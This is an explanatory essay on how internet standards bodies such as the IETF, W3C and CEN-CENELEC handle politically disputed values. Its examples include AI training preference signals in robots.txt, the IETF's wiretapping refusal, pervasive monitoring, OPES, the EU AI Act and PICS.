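# Designing technical AI protocols whose values are still politically disputed

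## What an internet standard can and cannot settle

An internet standard is a published technical description that lets software from different makers work together. A browser from one company can load a page from another company's server because both companies built their products to the same standards. Most standards deal with engineering questions, which engineers can settle by running tests. A few also depend on an opinion about what should be allowed, such as a format in which people tell websites not to track them or tell AI companies not to train on their photographs. Governments, companies and the public disagree about what should be allowed, and this is a value dispute because more technical facts would not end it.

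People have disputed the values in internet standards since at least the 1990s. The best-documented case is the collapse of P3P, a privacy protocol from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and the AI formats now being drafted raise similar disputes. How much a standard can do about these disputes depends on how standards are made and who has to follow them.

### Protocols and the bodies that write them

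A protocol is a set of rules for communication between devices or programs. The web's main protocol is HTTP. When someone opens a web page, the browser sends a request to the server, the computer that holds the page, and the server sends back a response. Each message carries a few short lines of labelled text, called headers, before its content. One header can specify that the content is plain text. Another, User-Agent, identifies the program that made the request. Its name reflects an old idea in web standards that a browser is a "user agent", software that acts for the person using it. That phrase already expresses a value, since it puts the browser on the user's side and not the website's.

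Standards bodies publish technical specifications that others may choose to follow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, maintains HTTP and many of the other protocols the web depends on. It has no formal membership, so anyone can join a mailing list and argue. By its own count, more than 7,000 people take part each year, formally as individuals rather than as delegates of their employers. The W3C, founded in 1994, writes specifications for web pages and browsers. Its members pay dues, which affects who gets heard. In *Strangers in a Strange Land*, Davidson, Morris and Courtney (2002), staff of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, noted that ordinary users could reach the W3C only through intermediaries such as non-profits. They added that an outsider who wanted to influence any technical draft might first need weeks or months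 of study.

### From draft to standard

An IETF standard starts as an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing. Anyone may submit one, and it lapses after six months unless its author replaces it. *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*, from the IETF AI Preferences Working Group, describes the steps that follow. If the subject falls to a working group, the group that drafts one specification, its chairs ask the mailing list whether to adopt the draft. Adopting a draft does not commit anyone to its contents. The group then rewrites the text under the rule of rough consensus, which means it must answer objections but not everyone must agree. Once no open issues remain, the chairs issue a last call, a final request for objections. The draft then goes to an area director, one of the managers who together make up the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). A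 second last call invites objections from the whole IETF, while volunteer experts check such things as security. If the IESG approves the draft, an editor publishes it as a numbered RFC (Request for Comments).

Not every RFC is a standard, which is easy to miss when someone cites one in an argument. Salz and Bradner (2026) distinguish several kinds of RFC in *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft revision of the IETF's rules. Some are only informational or experimental. Others, labeled Best Current Practice, record statements of principle or the preferred way to do something. Standards have two grades, Proposed Standard and Internet Standard, and the higher grade, Internet Standard, requires that several independent teams have implemented the specification and run it at length.

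A W3C standard goes through three main stages: Working Draft, Candidate Recommendation and Recommendation (Daoust, 2025, *Process 2025*). The working group decides on each move with the approval of W3C staff, and the last move also needs a review by the Advisory Committee, which represents the member organisations. The group must show working implementations along the way (W3C, 2020). Older accounts list a fourth stage, Proposed Recommendation, which the W3C removed in August 2025 (W3C, 2025).

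### Why nobody has to comply

*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do something, for those who want to do it, and adds that the IETF neither mandates its use nor polices it. In August 2012, the leaders of the IETF, the W3C and three other bodies signed a statement of the same principle. In the version given in *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills et al., 2013), adoption is voluntary and the market determines success.

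In *There Are No Standards Police* (2024), Mark Nottingham, who co-chairs the IETF group drafting a format for AI preferences, argues for keeping internet standards voluntary. He points out that for every success such as HTTP, hundreds of RFCs and W3C Recommendations never caught on. He thinks this is healthy, because if approval alone forced everyone to adopt a specification, companies and governments would fight far harder to control the process.

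Even voluntary standards can come with pressure to conform. Anyone who wants a website must do what browsers expect, and ten Oever (2019), in *Notes on networking standards and politics*, observes that conformance is often a condition of taking part in trade and communication. But this pressure works only where deviation hurts the deviator. A browser that ignores HTTP cannot load a page, which hurts its maker immediately. A program that collects pages for AI training works just as well if its operator ignores every request not to train on them. The need to interoperate therefore does little to enforce standards that carry values. Enforcement depends instead on reputation, the choices of a few large companies, or a law, regulation or contract that gives a signal consequences. Such legal backing can come late. Nottingham notes that many regulators now base their requirements on the W3C's accessibility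 work, which they took up years after it began.

### A three-line file

The file robots.txt shows how far a mere request can go. In 1994 Martijn Koster, who ran a website, found that crawlers, automated programs that fetch pages for search engines and others, were overwhelming it. He proposed that site owners publish a text file with rules on which crawlers may fetch which pages. Search engines took up the idea. According to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the file was for over 20 years a de facto standard, a format that people follow because large companies use it, whether or not a standards body approved it. A current example might read:

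```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The asterisk in the first line means that the rules apply to all crawlers. The second line permits them to fetch everything, since every path on a site begins with a slash. The third line is new and concerns what happens to a page after the crawler has it. It comes from *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), an Internet-Draft whose authors work at Google and Mozilla. A server can also send the same line as an HTTP header with a single page.

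The force of the older rules depended on how they were drafted. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), which turned the custom into an RFC, states that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules. The IETF's draft of the same name (2022), published three months earlier, used the phrase "expected to obey". The final RFC also states that a crawler that has downloaded the file MUST follow the rules it can parse. The request and the MUST are compatible because conforming to a standard is voluntary, so MUST binds only operators who claim to conform. Other operators may be rude to ignore the rules, but they break no promise by doing so.

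### Seven questions behind "train-ai=n"

The last line of the file is a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of what someone wants done or not done with their data or content. It is only ten characters long, but its meaning depends on seven questions, which the drafters of any such signal answer either explicitly or by omission. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) gives provisional answers. The September 2026 draft opens with a warning that the working group has not agreed on its contents, although the group's charter (IETF, *AI Preferences*) scheduled the text to reach the IESG in August.

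1. What do the words mean? "Train-ai" covers the use of content to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model, one that produces text, pictures or other material. A spam filter that learns from the same page falls outside it. The list of permitted words with their definitions is the vocabulary, and it has already moved: in May 2025 the line in the IETF's *Content Usage Preferences* (2025) read "ai=n".

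2. Who may speak? The declaring party is whoever makes the statement. From robots.txt a crawler's operator can infer only that the server is the source. If a newspaper's site carries a freelance photographer's picture, the newspaper's line covers the picture, whatever the photographer wants.

3. What does silence mean? Where there is no statement the preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson decline to recommend a default, the choice that software sends or assumes when nobody has made one. Under the older robots.txt rules, silence is permission. Some typing errors also amount to silence. A site owner who writes "Train-AI=n" has stated nothing, because the labels must be in lower case.

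4. Which of two conflicting statements wins? The more restrictive one, so a single "n" outweighs any number of "y"s from other parties. For the Allow and Disallow lines of the same file the rule runs the other way, and permission wins a tie. Time matters as well: a line that a site owner adds today does not reach the copies a crawler took yesterday.

5. What must the receiver do? Nothing. Keller and Thomson write that anyone who receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. Under the charter, technical enforcement, the authentication of crawlers and the auditing of AI training are all out of scope.

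6. What exceptions hold? A contract will usually override the signal, so a publisher can license its archive to one AI company and leave the "n" in place for the rest. Exceptions in copyright law also survive. Where the law lets someone use a work without permission, the "n" does not take that right away.

7. Who may change the words? Anyone may build a larger vocabulary around these terms, but an addition to the list itself takes a further standards-track RFC, with the last calls and reviews that involves.

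Several of these answers look like refusals to answer, but they still have effects. If the drafters leave "unknown" open, the decision passes to the company whose crawler has collected the content. This may be the only text a divided group could agree on, but it still treats an author who has never heard of robots.txt differently from a company that has.

### Whether protocols are political

Engineers disagree about whether observations like that belong in their work. Ten Oever, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, conducted 39 interviews, observed meetings and mailing lists, and sorted the engineers' views into five positions. The resulting draft, written for a human rights group at the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart, expired in March 2020 without becoming an RFC. It is good evidence of what people in that community believed, but it has no authority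 beyond that.

The drafter of a protocol must either specify what software should conclude from a missing line or leave that decision to the software's owner, and neither choice is neutral between authors and AI companies. Specifying only the syntax and how to parse it, and leaving the rest to lawyers, therefore does not keep politics out of the protocol. This is a problem for the view that technology is neutral and that politics begins only when people use it.

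Other engineers hold that some protocols are political under some conditions. They would have the drafter check each feature for political aspects and focus on the features that have them, spending a great deal of effort on the definition of training and almost none on whether a tab may replace a space. Others think every protocol is political at times, because nobody can predict the effects of a design on a system as large as the internet. They would have the drafter think through the likely effects of even the dull parts.

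Others argue that the network has requirements of its own, much as cars needed paved roads and parking lots. For a protocol, the main requirement is that people can deploy it gradually. A drafter who accepts this view first asks what the existing network can support. Putting AI preferences in robots.txt, a file that crawlers already fetch, fits this approach.

The claim at the far end is that protocols are inherently political. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom ten Oever cites on this point, argued that those with the means to introduce a technology have often reshaped society to suit it. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig makes a related point with the phrase "code is law", which Davidson and colleagues use to argue that narrow technical choices can affect people's rights more than ordinary policymaking does. A drafter who followed Winner would ask who takes part in the decisions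 and who gains from each choice, while one who followed Lessig would treat a technical constraint as carefully as a legislator treats a statute.

Lessig's phrase "code is law" fits some technologies better than others. A digital lock on an e-book stops the reader from copying a page even where the law would allow it. A "train-ai=n" preference doesn't block AI training, and Keller and Thomson state that preferences are not a security mechanism. The preference becomes legally binding only if a legislature or a court makes it so.

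Ten Oever concludes that a protocol in isolation might not be political, but its design, deployment and use are. The IETF's leadership had conceded part of this long before. Alvestrand wrote that "The Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF", and in the same memo told engineers not to take the lead where they lack the competence. The case-by-case position is probably the most useful of the five for someone finishing a draft, because it directs effort to particular features. Its weakness is that the drafter decides which features are political, and a drafter at a large company may see no politics in a default that suits the company.

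### Disputes that evidence can end

Judging case by case also means separating factual disagreements from value disputes, which usually occur together. Davidson and colleagues describe a factual disagreement about IPv6, a new generation of internet addresses. Under the standard the IETF published in 1998, a computer's address would in many cases derive from the permanent number of its network card. Critics warned that others could then monitor a user who disconnected and reconnected from somewhere else. Engineers can check this by connecting the same laptop at home and in a café and comparing the addresses. They can also test the optional scheme the IETF published in January 2001, which avoids the hardware number.

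Cookies, the small records that a site leaves in a visitor's browser, produced a dispute over values. Netscape introduced them in the mid-1990s. They let a shop remember a customer's basket, but they also let an advertiser record which sites a person visits. People can agree entirely on how this works and still disagree about whether the advertiser should be allowed to do it without asking. Measuring the tracking more precisely would not settle that disagreement.

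A drafter can tell disputes about facts from disputes about values by asking who would change sides if everyone accepted the same facts. Evidence can show how many crawlers read the line "train-ai=n" and what a refusal costs an AI developer. But a novelist who believes that nobody may train on her book without permission would not change her mind on learning that the cost is high. Even in the IPv6 case, somebody had to decide whether to switch on the optional new scheme for people who had never heard of it, and no experiment with a laptop could settle that.

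## Deciding whether to take a value dispute into a standard

A working group whose subject involves a value dispute can refuse the work, take a side, or accept the work with conditions. The IETF has done all three, and its leaders published their reasons each time. The dispute usually continued elsewhere, in another standards body, a national parliament or the choices of browser makers. A drafter therefore has to consider where the dispute will go next as well as what the text should say.

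### Refusing the work: wiretapping

In 1999 an IETF working group was designing a protocol that would let the separate parts of an internet telephone switch communicate. Many countries, including the United States, require telephone companies to be able to tell the police who is calling whom and hand over the audio of selected calls. Some participants asked whether the protocol should have features for this. The IETF had never added such a feature before, and its leaders put the question to the whole organisation.

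Nearly 500 people subscribed to a new mailing list on whether to build in a wiretapping feature, and about one in ten posted to it. Twenty-nine people then spoke at a meeting in Washington. Some held that governments have no right to wiretap. Others expected someone to build the feature anyway and preferred that the people who had developed the technology do it. In a show of hands, few wanted the feature and many opposed it, but a large part of the room abstained. Bradner (1999), in *When in Washington*, wrote that rough consensus usually requires 80 percent or more and judged that opposition to all such work had not reached that level.

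The refusal came the following May, in the IAB and IESG's *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804, 2000). The IAB, or Internet Architecture Board, is the committee that advises the IETF on the overall design of the internet. The two committees argued mostly from premises that a supporter of police wiretaps could accept. Wiretapping laws differ between countries while IETF protocols run across all of them, so the work is better done by a body whose authority matches a single legal system. Extra features also make a protocol more complex, and complexity tends to produce security flaws. A wiretap feature must also work without alerting the person under surveillance. The designers of an encrypted conference call, for instance, would have to keep participants from knowing who else was receiving the keys, which would weaken the system for everyone, even when nobody is being wiretapped.

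The committees also doubted that the feature would achieve much. The police could already tap unencrypted traffic with ordinary diagnostic tools, and no engineering solution would let them read traffic that the users' own machines had encrypted.

The IAB and IESG took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because the IETF had no consensus and a protocol cannot detect the morality of an act "on the wire". Their definition of wiretapping therefore left out whether a tap is legal. It covered any deliberate, targeted delivery of a message to a third party without the sender's or recipients' knowledge, where the sender expected confidentiality. Taking no position on wiretapping was still not neutral, since the committees restated their belief that users need strong encryption. But it relied on the IETF's existing commitment to security, which people who disagreed about the police could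 share.

Those who predicted that somebody would build the feature anyway were right. Some telephone standards organisations had already added interception features. According to *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards*, in Internet Policy Review, legislators left the technical details open, and law enforcement authorities shaped them by taking part in standards work elsewhere. In October 2004 three engineers published Cisco's architecture for lawful interception as an informational RFC. One of them, Fred Baker, had chaired the IETF when it refused the work. He later recommended the document to network operators who were discussing the subject (Baker 2005, *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*). Publishing the design was consistent with the refusal, because the IETF had encouraged engineers in its 2000 memo to publish wiretapping designs so that others could look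 for flaws. By refusing the work, the IETF kept interception out of its own standards but gave up any influence over how other bodies designed it.

### Taking a side: mass surveillance and end users

In November 2013, five months after the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden began disclosing the extent of American surveillance, the IETF discussed the subject at a general meeting. This time participants strongly agreed that pervasive monitoring is an attack. Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) recorded that agreement in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, published as RFC 7258, a Best Current Practice with the consensus of the whole IETF. They defined pervasive monitoring as widespread, often covert surveillance that indiscriminately gathers the content of messages or data about them.

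"Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" (RFC 7258) uses "attack" in a technical sense, for behaviour that subverts what the communicating parties intend without their agreement, regardless of motive. An intelligence agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all collect traffic with the same technique, so engineers cannot design a protocol that blocks the criminal but admits the agency, however good the agency's reasons may be. They should therefore design against all three.

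The last step contains a value judgement. Someone who believes the police need access could accept that a protocol cannot tell listeners apart and conclude that it should admit them all. Only someone who puts the intentions of the people communicating first would conclude that it should keep them all out. Bortzmeyer (2014), in *RFC 7258*, welcomed the memo as excellent and called it 100 percent political.

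The memo also had to address the objection that operators inspect traffic to manage networks and spam filters have to read mail. Farrell and Tschofenig conceded that making networks unmanageable would not be acceptable, and left the balance to emerge from actual cases. They required little of drafters. Anyone developing an IETF specification must have a good answer if asked whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to the work and how they have considered it, but the document does not need a special section on the subject.

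Farrell and Tschofenig placed the legal and political side of surveillance outside the IETF's scope, and governments have contested the resulting protocols in their own networks. The proposed Encrypted Client Hello, for example, would hide which secure site a person is visiting from anyone watching the connection. In August 2020, Nottingham wrote in *RFC 8890*, a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, that China had reportedly started blocking connections that use it.

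Nottingham's post defended *The Internet is for End Users*, a memo he had written for the IAB that took a much broader position. He argued that when the interests of end users conflict with those of other parties, the IETF should favour the end users. He counted as end users all the people whose activities the standards support, even indirectly, such as someone whose photograph is processed by a system or someone who walks into a room full of sensors. His reasons were that the IETF says it works for a better human society, and that it would deservedly lose the public's trust if it put equipment vendors first.

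A few critics replied that the IETF should stick to technology, which would mean publishing any technically sound proposal regardless of its effects. Nottingham answered that some standards bodies do work that way, and that the IETF's approval carries weight because it can reject proposals.

A harder objection concerned the IETF's authority. It had standardised DNS-over-HTTPS, which encrypts the lookups a browser uses to turn a site's name into a network address. This gives dissidents privacy but can also bypass filters that British law required. In the UK Parliament, Baroness Thornton, a child safety advocate, complained of decisions by "obscure technical groups, peopled largely by the employees of the big internet companies". In the APNIC post, Nottingham replied that browser makers had designed and deployed the protocol and that the IETF could not have stopped them. He admitted that the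 IETF should have consulted the people it was likely to affect, but he would not give any government a veto, because every government where the internet operates could then claim one. One reader, Andrew Campling, commented that in a democracy the government represents the end users. Nottingham's memo addresses this only in part, by noting that what one government wants may harm people in another country.

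The rule helps least when end users disagree with each other. Nottingham counted both publishers and readers as end users, and his only advice for such conflicts was to minimise the harm. He left each working group to decide by consensus what counts as a "negative impact". A novelist who objects to AI training and a student who relies on the resulting chatbot are both end users, so someone drafting an AI preference signal cannot choose between them by following "favour the end user".

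### Accepting the work on conditions: altering pages in transit

The Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES) proposal reached the IETF in 2000. It concerned intermediaries, machines between a website and its reader that would change content on the way. They might scan a page for viruses, translate it or insert local news. One critic on the IETF's mailing list called the idea "deeply evil." In August 2001 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warned that the draft charter could help governments censor content without readers knowing.

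The dispute was about consent. Under the one-party consent model, a service needs authorisation from either the content provider or the end user, but not from both. In *IAB Architectural and Policy Considerations for Open Pluggable Edge Services* (RFC 3238), Floyd and Daigle (2002) made this a requirement on the IAB's behalf, but agreed with the CDT that it was not enough.

Floyd and Daigle illustrated the problem with an example involving Steve Bellovin, a security expert and IAB member. Suppose a reader requests Bellovin's paper on computer viruses and the reader's scanning service rejects it. The paper may contain a virus, by accident or design. The scanner may also have mistaken a paper about viruses for a virus, or an intruder may have altered the scanner to reject everything Bellovin writes. The reader authorised the scanner but can hardly tell these cases apart, because it runs on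 someone else's machine. Bellovin has the strongest reason to find out, yet he never agreed to the service and may not know that it exists. Floyd and Daigle therefore wanted the party who had not consented to be able to find out what was happening.

They did not accept the risk of misuse as a reason to refuse. They wrote that people can modify many protocols for antisocial ends, and that it is better to design the protocol so that others can more easily detect misuse. The IAB set out nine considerations for the work to address, and the IESG approved the working group in February 2002 (Allison, 2002, *OPES WG approved*). Two and a half years later, *Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES) Treatment of IAB Considerations* (Barbir and Rousskov, 2004) explained how the group had responded.

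| The IAB's condition | The group's response | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The provider or the reader authorises the service | A mandatory rule in the architecture | An operator can ignore the rule |
| Content providers can detect what is done to their pages | Each intermediary attaches a trace, a note of its presence, to the message | The trace usually goes to the reader, so the provider may have to ask for it |
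| Readers can detect intermediaries | The same mandatory trace | An intermediary in stealth mode leaves no trace |
| Readers can get the original page | A mandatory way to bypass the service | The bypass may not work if no original exists |

The second row shows how a condition can weaken as engineers implement it. Floyd and Daigle wanted content providers to be notified. The group objected that notifications would add to the messages a provider had to process, perhaps doubling them. It added that an earlier protocol for reporting to providers had not caught on because it left out the details that providers wanted. The group made notification optional and relied on traces.

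Barbir and Rousskov acknowledged that no OPES mechanism can stop an intermediary from secretly copying an unencrypted page. Digital signatures can reveal that someone has altered a page, if the provider signs it and the reader checks the signature.

The conditions also applied only to the new work. ICAP, an older protocol for the same purpose, was already in wide use. When the IETF published a description of it in 2003, the IESG noted that ICAP did not address the IAB's concerns. The OPES group closed in March 2007, according to the group history in the IETF's *Open Pluggable Edge Services (opes)*. The wider argument continued, and in 2020 Nottingham wrote that the IETF had received many proposals to let networks decrypt or intercept secure web connections and had approved none of them.

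### When a legislature hands over the question

The IETF took up these disputes on its own initiative or at the request of engineers. The EU's legislature, by contrast, has left part of a value dispute to standards bodies. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not say what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that companies can use to meet the Act's requirements.

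These are harmonised standards, part of a system the EU set up in 1985. If the Commission accepts one and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which follows it complies with the law. Companies may comply by other means, but the presumption is valuable. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which reports interviews with 23 European organisations developing AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. The system worked well for steel pipes and electric plugs, where national standards already existed and the task was to reconcile them. No comparable national standards existed for what an AI system may do to someone's rights.

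The European standards supporting the AI Act are late. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, and asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). At a meeting in Copenhagen a month later, the Commission stressed that the overdue standards were urgent, and CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* described them as being at varying stages of maturity. That same week the Commission proposed a package to simplify digital rules, as reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. Part of the package would postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems until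 supporting standards are available, so further delays to the standards could also delay those duties.

The target quarter is nearly over. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission begins its review of a standard when CEN and CENELEC publish it, and the legal presumption applies only if a citation follows. A standard published in December 2026 would therefore still need to be reviewed.

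Critics object that private bodies have no authority to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Nottingham makes a more general version of this argument in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025). He writes that engineers can weigh technical arguments but are poorly placed to judge a direct conflict between values outside their expertise, and that they usually fail to agree when they try. He is concerned about legislatures delegating contested decisions to technical bodies that do not represent the public, but does not object to private groups changing society by coordinating with each other.

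The committee adds to the concern by keeping its projects confidential while they are in progress, whereas anyone can read an IETF mailing list. A complaint to the European Ombudsman describes questions put to the Commission about the committee's transparency and its range of experts. The October measures may speed up the drafting, but they also concentrate it among people who were already involved.

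Defenders can reply that the legislature still makes the decision, because the standards are voluntary and the Commission reviews the substance of each one against the Act before giving it legal effect. *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards* adds that standards and legal values are already connected in practice, for example in energy labels and limits on headphone volume. This reply works where the law is specific, since a reviewer can check, for instance, whether a standard requires the records that the Act requires. But if the Act only calls for risk that is "judged to be acceptable", the reviewer has no figure to check the standard against, and the committee's answer may become the rule in practice. The headphone case is easier because doctors can measure how hearing damage depends on volume.

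### Requiring disclosure instead of an answer

In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that standards bodies should avoid two pathways, and they propose ethical disclosure by default instead. In the first pathway, a body answers the hard moral questions itself, which raises the problem of whether it has the authority to do so. In the second, it follows whatever consensus it finds, as one major standards organisation whose history they studied has usually done. Where no real consensus exists, this gives a false sense of safety and leaves AI developers to decide what fairness means.

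Their third pathway is ethical disclosure by default. The standard would specify minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the moral judgement to people closer to each use. For software that ranks job applicants, such a standard could require the provider to report how often the software wrongly rejects qualified men and women, without setting a maximum gap between the two rates. An employer, a staff council or a regulator could then use the figures to decide whether the gap is acceptable, and the provider could not choose a flattering measure.

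This division of labour is sensible where the people who receive the information can act on it, but wiretapping is a case where it fails. Suppose the IETF had responded in 1999 by permitting interception features on condition that manufacturers disclosed them. A buyer could have chosen a different telephone system, but the person under surveillance would still not have known, because a wiretap depends on secrecy. The feature would also have weakened security for every other user of the system. Disclosure leaves the feature in place, so it does not help people who object to the feature itself.

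OPES required every intermediary to leave a trace, but an intermediary that broke this disclosure rule could go unnoticed. Disclosure needs someone who can check it from outside and someone with the power to respond. An auditor could check the hiring software's disclosed error rates by running it on test applications. A job applicant who reads those rates cannot make the employer use different software, so a disclosure standard protects that applicant only if a court, a regulator or a staff council can.

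### Signs that point to one response or another

It makes sense for a standards body to refuse a feature that would damage, for people on both sides of the dispute, something the body has already agreed to protect. A feature that works only if one party does not know about it is a strong warning sign. If another body has authority over the same territory as the law in question, a standards body that refuses should expect the work to move there and accept that it will have little say in the result.

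A standards group needs agreement among its members before it takes a side in a value dispute. In 2000 and in 2014 the IETF's leaders gave the same technical reason, that a protocol cannot distinguish listeners by their motives. They could go further in 2014 because the community by then agreed that protocols should be designed to resist mass surveillance. A group with a large block of abstainers, as in Washington, does not have that agreement, and a firm statement would only hide the split. Groups sometimes go ahead while their members remain divided, as the W3C did with copy protection for video, but such a decision reflects the group's procedure and does not show that a side has won the argument.

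Attaching conditions to a standard makes sense when opponents can name a change that would satisfy them. The CDT opposed OPES in August 2001. By late September, a participant had suggested specific privacy and integrity requirements, and the CDT's representative had softened that position on the assumption that the group could adopt them. A chair can ask each objector which requirement would remove the objection. If the answer is "none", conditions will not settle the dispute. If the objector names one, the group should check who would notice a breach, since a breach that nobody notices can't be corrected.

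When users hold opposed but reasonable views and the software does not need a single answer to work, the group can leave the choice to them by using a format that allows several answers. AI training preferences are closer to this case than to wiretapping, because a crawler can handle a "y" from one site and an "n" from the next.

When a legislature has handed the question to the drafters, they should check what the law has already decided. If it sets the threshold, they can work out how to measure it. If it does not, they can still specify the tests and the reporting, and ask the legislature or regulator to set the threshold. Nottingham suggests making such choices in a separate forum that the policymaker controls and technical experts can join. The forum would decide how existing standards should serve a stated policy, but it could not invent new technology. The Commission presented a plan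 for such a forum on internet security standards at an IETF meeting in 2025.

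## Building a format that can carry more than one answer

A working group that leaves a value dispute to its users needs a format in which every side can record its answer. Engineers usually start by separating mechanism, the part of a system that carries out decisions, from policy, the decisions themselves. For example, an operating system checks a list of permitted users before it opens a file, but the file's owner writes the list. The programmers who built the check never had to decide who may read a company's payroll.

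In 2002, Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues extended this thinking to the whole internet in *Tussle in Cyberspace*. They used "tussle" to mean the continuing struggle between parties with opposed interests, such as users, network operators, copyright holders and governments. They argued that engineers cannot settle these struggles in advance and should build systems that let them play out without damaging everything else.

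One of the principles Clark and his co-authors propose is to design for variation in outcome, so that the result can differ from place to place. Email lets users choose the server that handles their mail, so someone who wants strict spam filtering can pick a server that offers it and still write to people whose servers don't. Where a system allows only one outcome, the losers tend to work around it. In one of their examples, a home internet provider charges extra to customers who run a server, and some customers respond by disguising their traffic.

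Another principle is to keep disputed functions separate from undisputed ones, even when no technical reason requires it. Domain names break this rule because they identify machines, which is uncontroversial, but also carry brands, which people sue over. Trademark disputes therefore spread to the system that computers use to find each other. Clark and colleagues thought that names that express trademarks should do as little else as possible. The new AI line in robots.txt follows the principle, since a crawler whose operator rejects "train-ai=n" can still read the older lines about which pages to fetch.

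### PICS and labels that anyone can write

The W3C tried this approach in the mid-1990s, when several governments wanted to restrict what people could publish online, mostly to protect children. The US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to put pornography where children could reach it. The Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) was an alternative in which publishers could post what they liked and software on the reader's side would filter it. Resnick and Miller, who helped create the design, explained it in *PICS* (1996).

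In the first of three steps, a rating service publishes a vocabulary that software can read. Resnick and Miller's example is the American film industry's rating scheme, which has one category with five values from G to NC-17. Labels would record these values as the numbers 0 to 4, and software would use the service's description to interpret 1 as PG. A service can translate the description into other languages without changing any label.

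Next, somebody attaches a label to a page. The publisher can do it, or an outsider can do it without the publisher's consent. The Simon Wiesenthal Center, which campaigns against antisemitism, could label neo-Nazi sites and distribute the labels from a separate server called a label bureau. Here is a label adapted from their sample, with capitals in place of the two web addresses:

```
(PICS-1.1 "RATING-SERVICE" labels
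 on "1996.03.01T09:00-0500"
 until "1997.02.28T23:59-0500"
 for "PAGE"
 by "Jane Roe"
 ratings (l 3 s 2 v 0))
```

Jane Roe gave the page a 3 for language, a 2 for sex and a 0 for violence. The label expires after a year and contains no instruction to block anything.

Last, the reader's software compares the label with settings that a parent or other supervisor has chosen. A parent who accepts language up to level 2 will block this page, and one who accepts level 3 for language and 2 for sex will let it through. The parent also chooses whether to block or allow unlabelled pages.

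Resnick and Miller called PICS "values-neutral" because it could accommodate any set of categories and any criteria. They compared it to a rule that specifies where a label goes on a package and in what font, but not its content. A church group and a civil liberties group could each run a rating service, and families could choose between them.

In *Tyranny in the Infrastructure*, Lessig (1997) replied that "PICS is the devil". He agreed that the format did not discriminate between viewpoints, but objected that the filter could sit anywhere between publisher and reader, including on an employer's network, at an internet provider or at a national border. A common format would therefore help China or Singapore as much as a worried parent. ACLU lawyers and campaigners, who had fought the Communications Decency Act, added that idiosyncratic speakers would be among the first to disappear from view.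 According to an O'Reilly book, PICS became by far the most controversial project of the W3C's first five years.

The reply came in a document that its author revised for years. Resnick (1999), in *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, split filtering into six jobs, from choosing a vocabulary to running the software, and asked which of them PICS made easier for a government to take over. His answers differ by case:

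| What a government might do | Does PICS make it easier? | Resnick's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block its own list of banned sites | No | A single vendor's product can already do this |
| Make publishers rate their own pages | Somewhat | The government need not design a format, and filters can already read the labels |
| Make everyone filter by private organisations' labels | Yes | Without a common format this would have been difficult |

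Resnick also conceded that easier controls would lead to more controls overall, because "when the price of something drops, more of it will be consumed." He expected some people to use individual controls in place of central ones, but said the size of that effect was not obvious. Software on a person's own computer did not guarantee individual control either. Boston, he noted, required a filtering product on all internet-connected computers in its public schools. The W3C could in theory have licensed PICS only for approved uses, but Resnick thought the W3C was not competent to decide who deserved a licence.

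Lessig and Resnick agreed on more than their tone suggests, and in 1998 they co-wrote *Architectures of Mandated Access Controls*. PICS was neutral about which pages a filter should block, but it favored more filtering overall because it made filtering easier for everyone. It is hard to judge whether that would have produced the censorship Lessig feared, because most publishers never labelled their pages and the W3C replaced PICS in 2009.

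### Geopriv and rules that travel with a location

Unlike PICS, which attached other people's opinions to a page, the IETF's Geopriv working group let people attach their own instructions to data about them. The group began around 2000, after the IETF's leaders received several proposals that ignored privacy in sending people's locations over the internet.

*Geopriv Requirements* (Cuellar, Morris and colleagues, 2004), published as RFC 3693, sets out the design. A device such as a phone works out its location and sends it to a location server. The server applies the rules of a Rule Maker, usually the device's owner, and sends the recipient the version those rules allow. One rule might be "my co-workers can be told the city I am currently in". The Rule Maker may be someone other than the person being located. A parent may set the rules for a child's phone, and a company that owns a phone may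 let the employee set them.

A location server can enforce the rule about co-workers by withholding the street address, but it cannot control what they do with the information they receive. Geopriv therefore sends a small set of core rules along with the location. Cuellar and colleagues wrote that rules "must be obeyed; they are not advisory", but acknowledged that a rule against keeping a location for more than two days might depend partly on local law and custom. The IETF had no way to make recipients comply.

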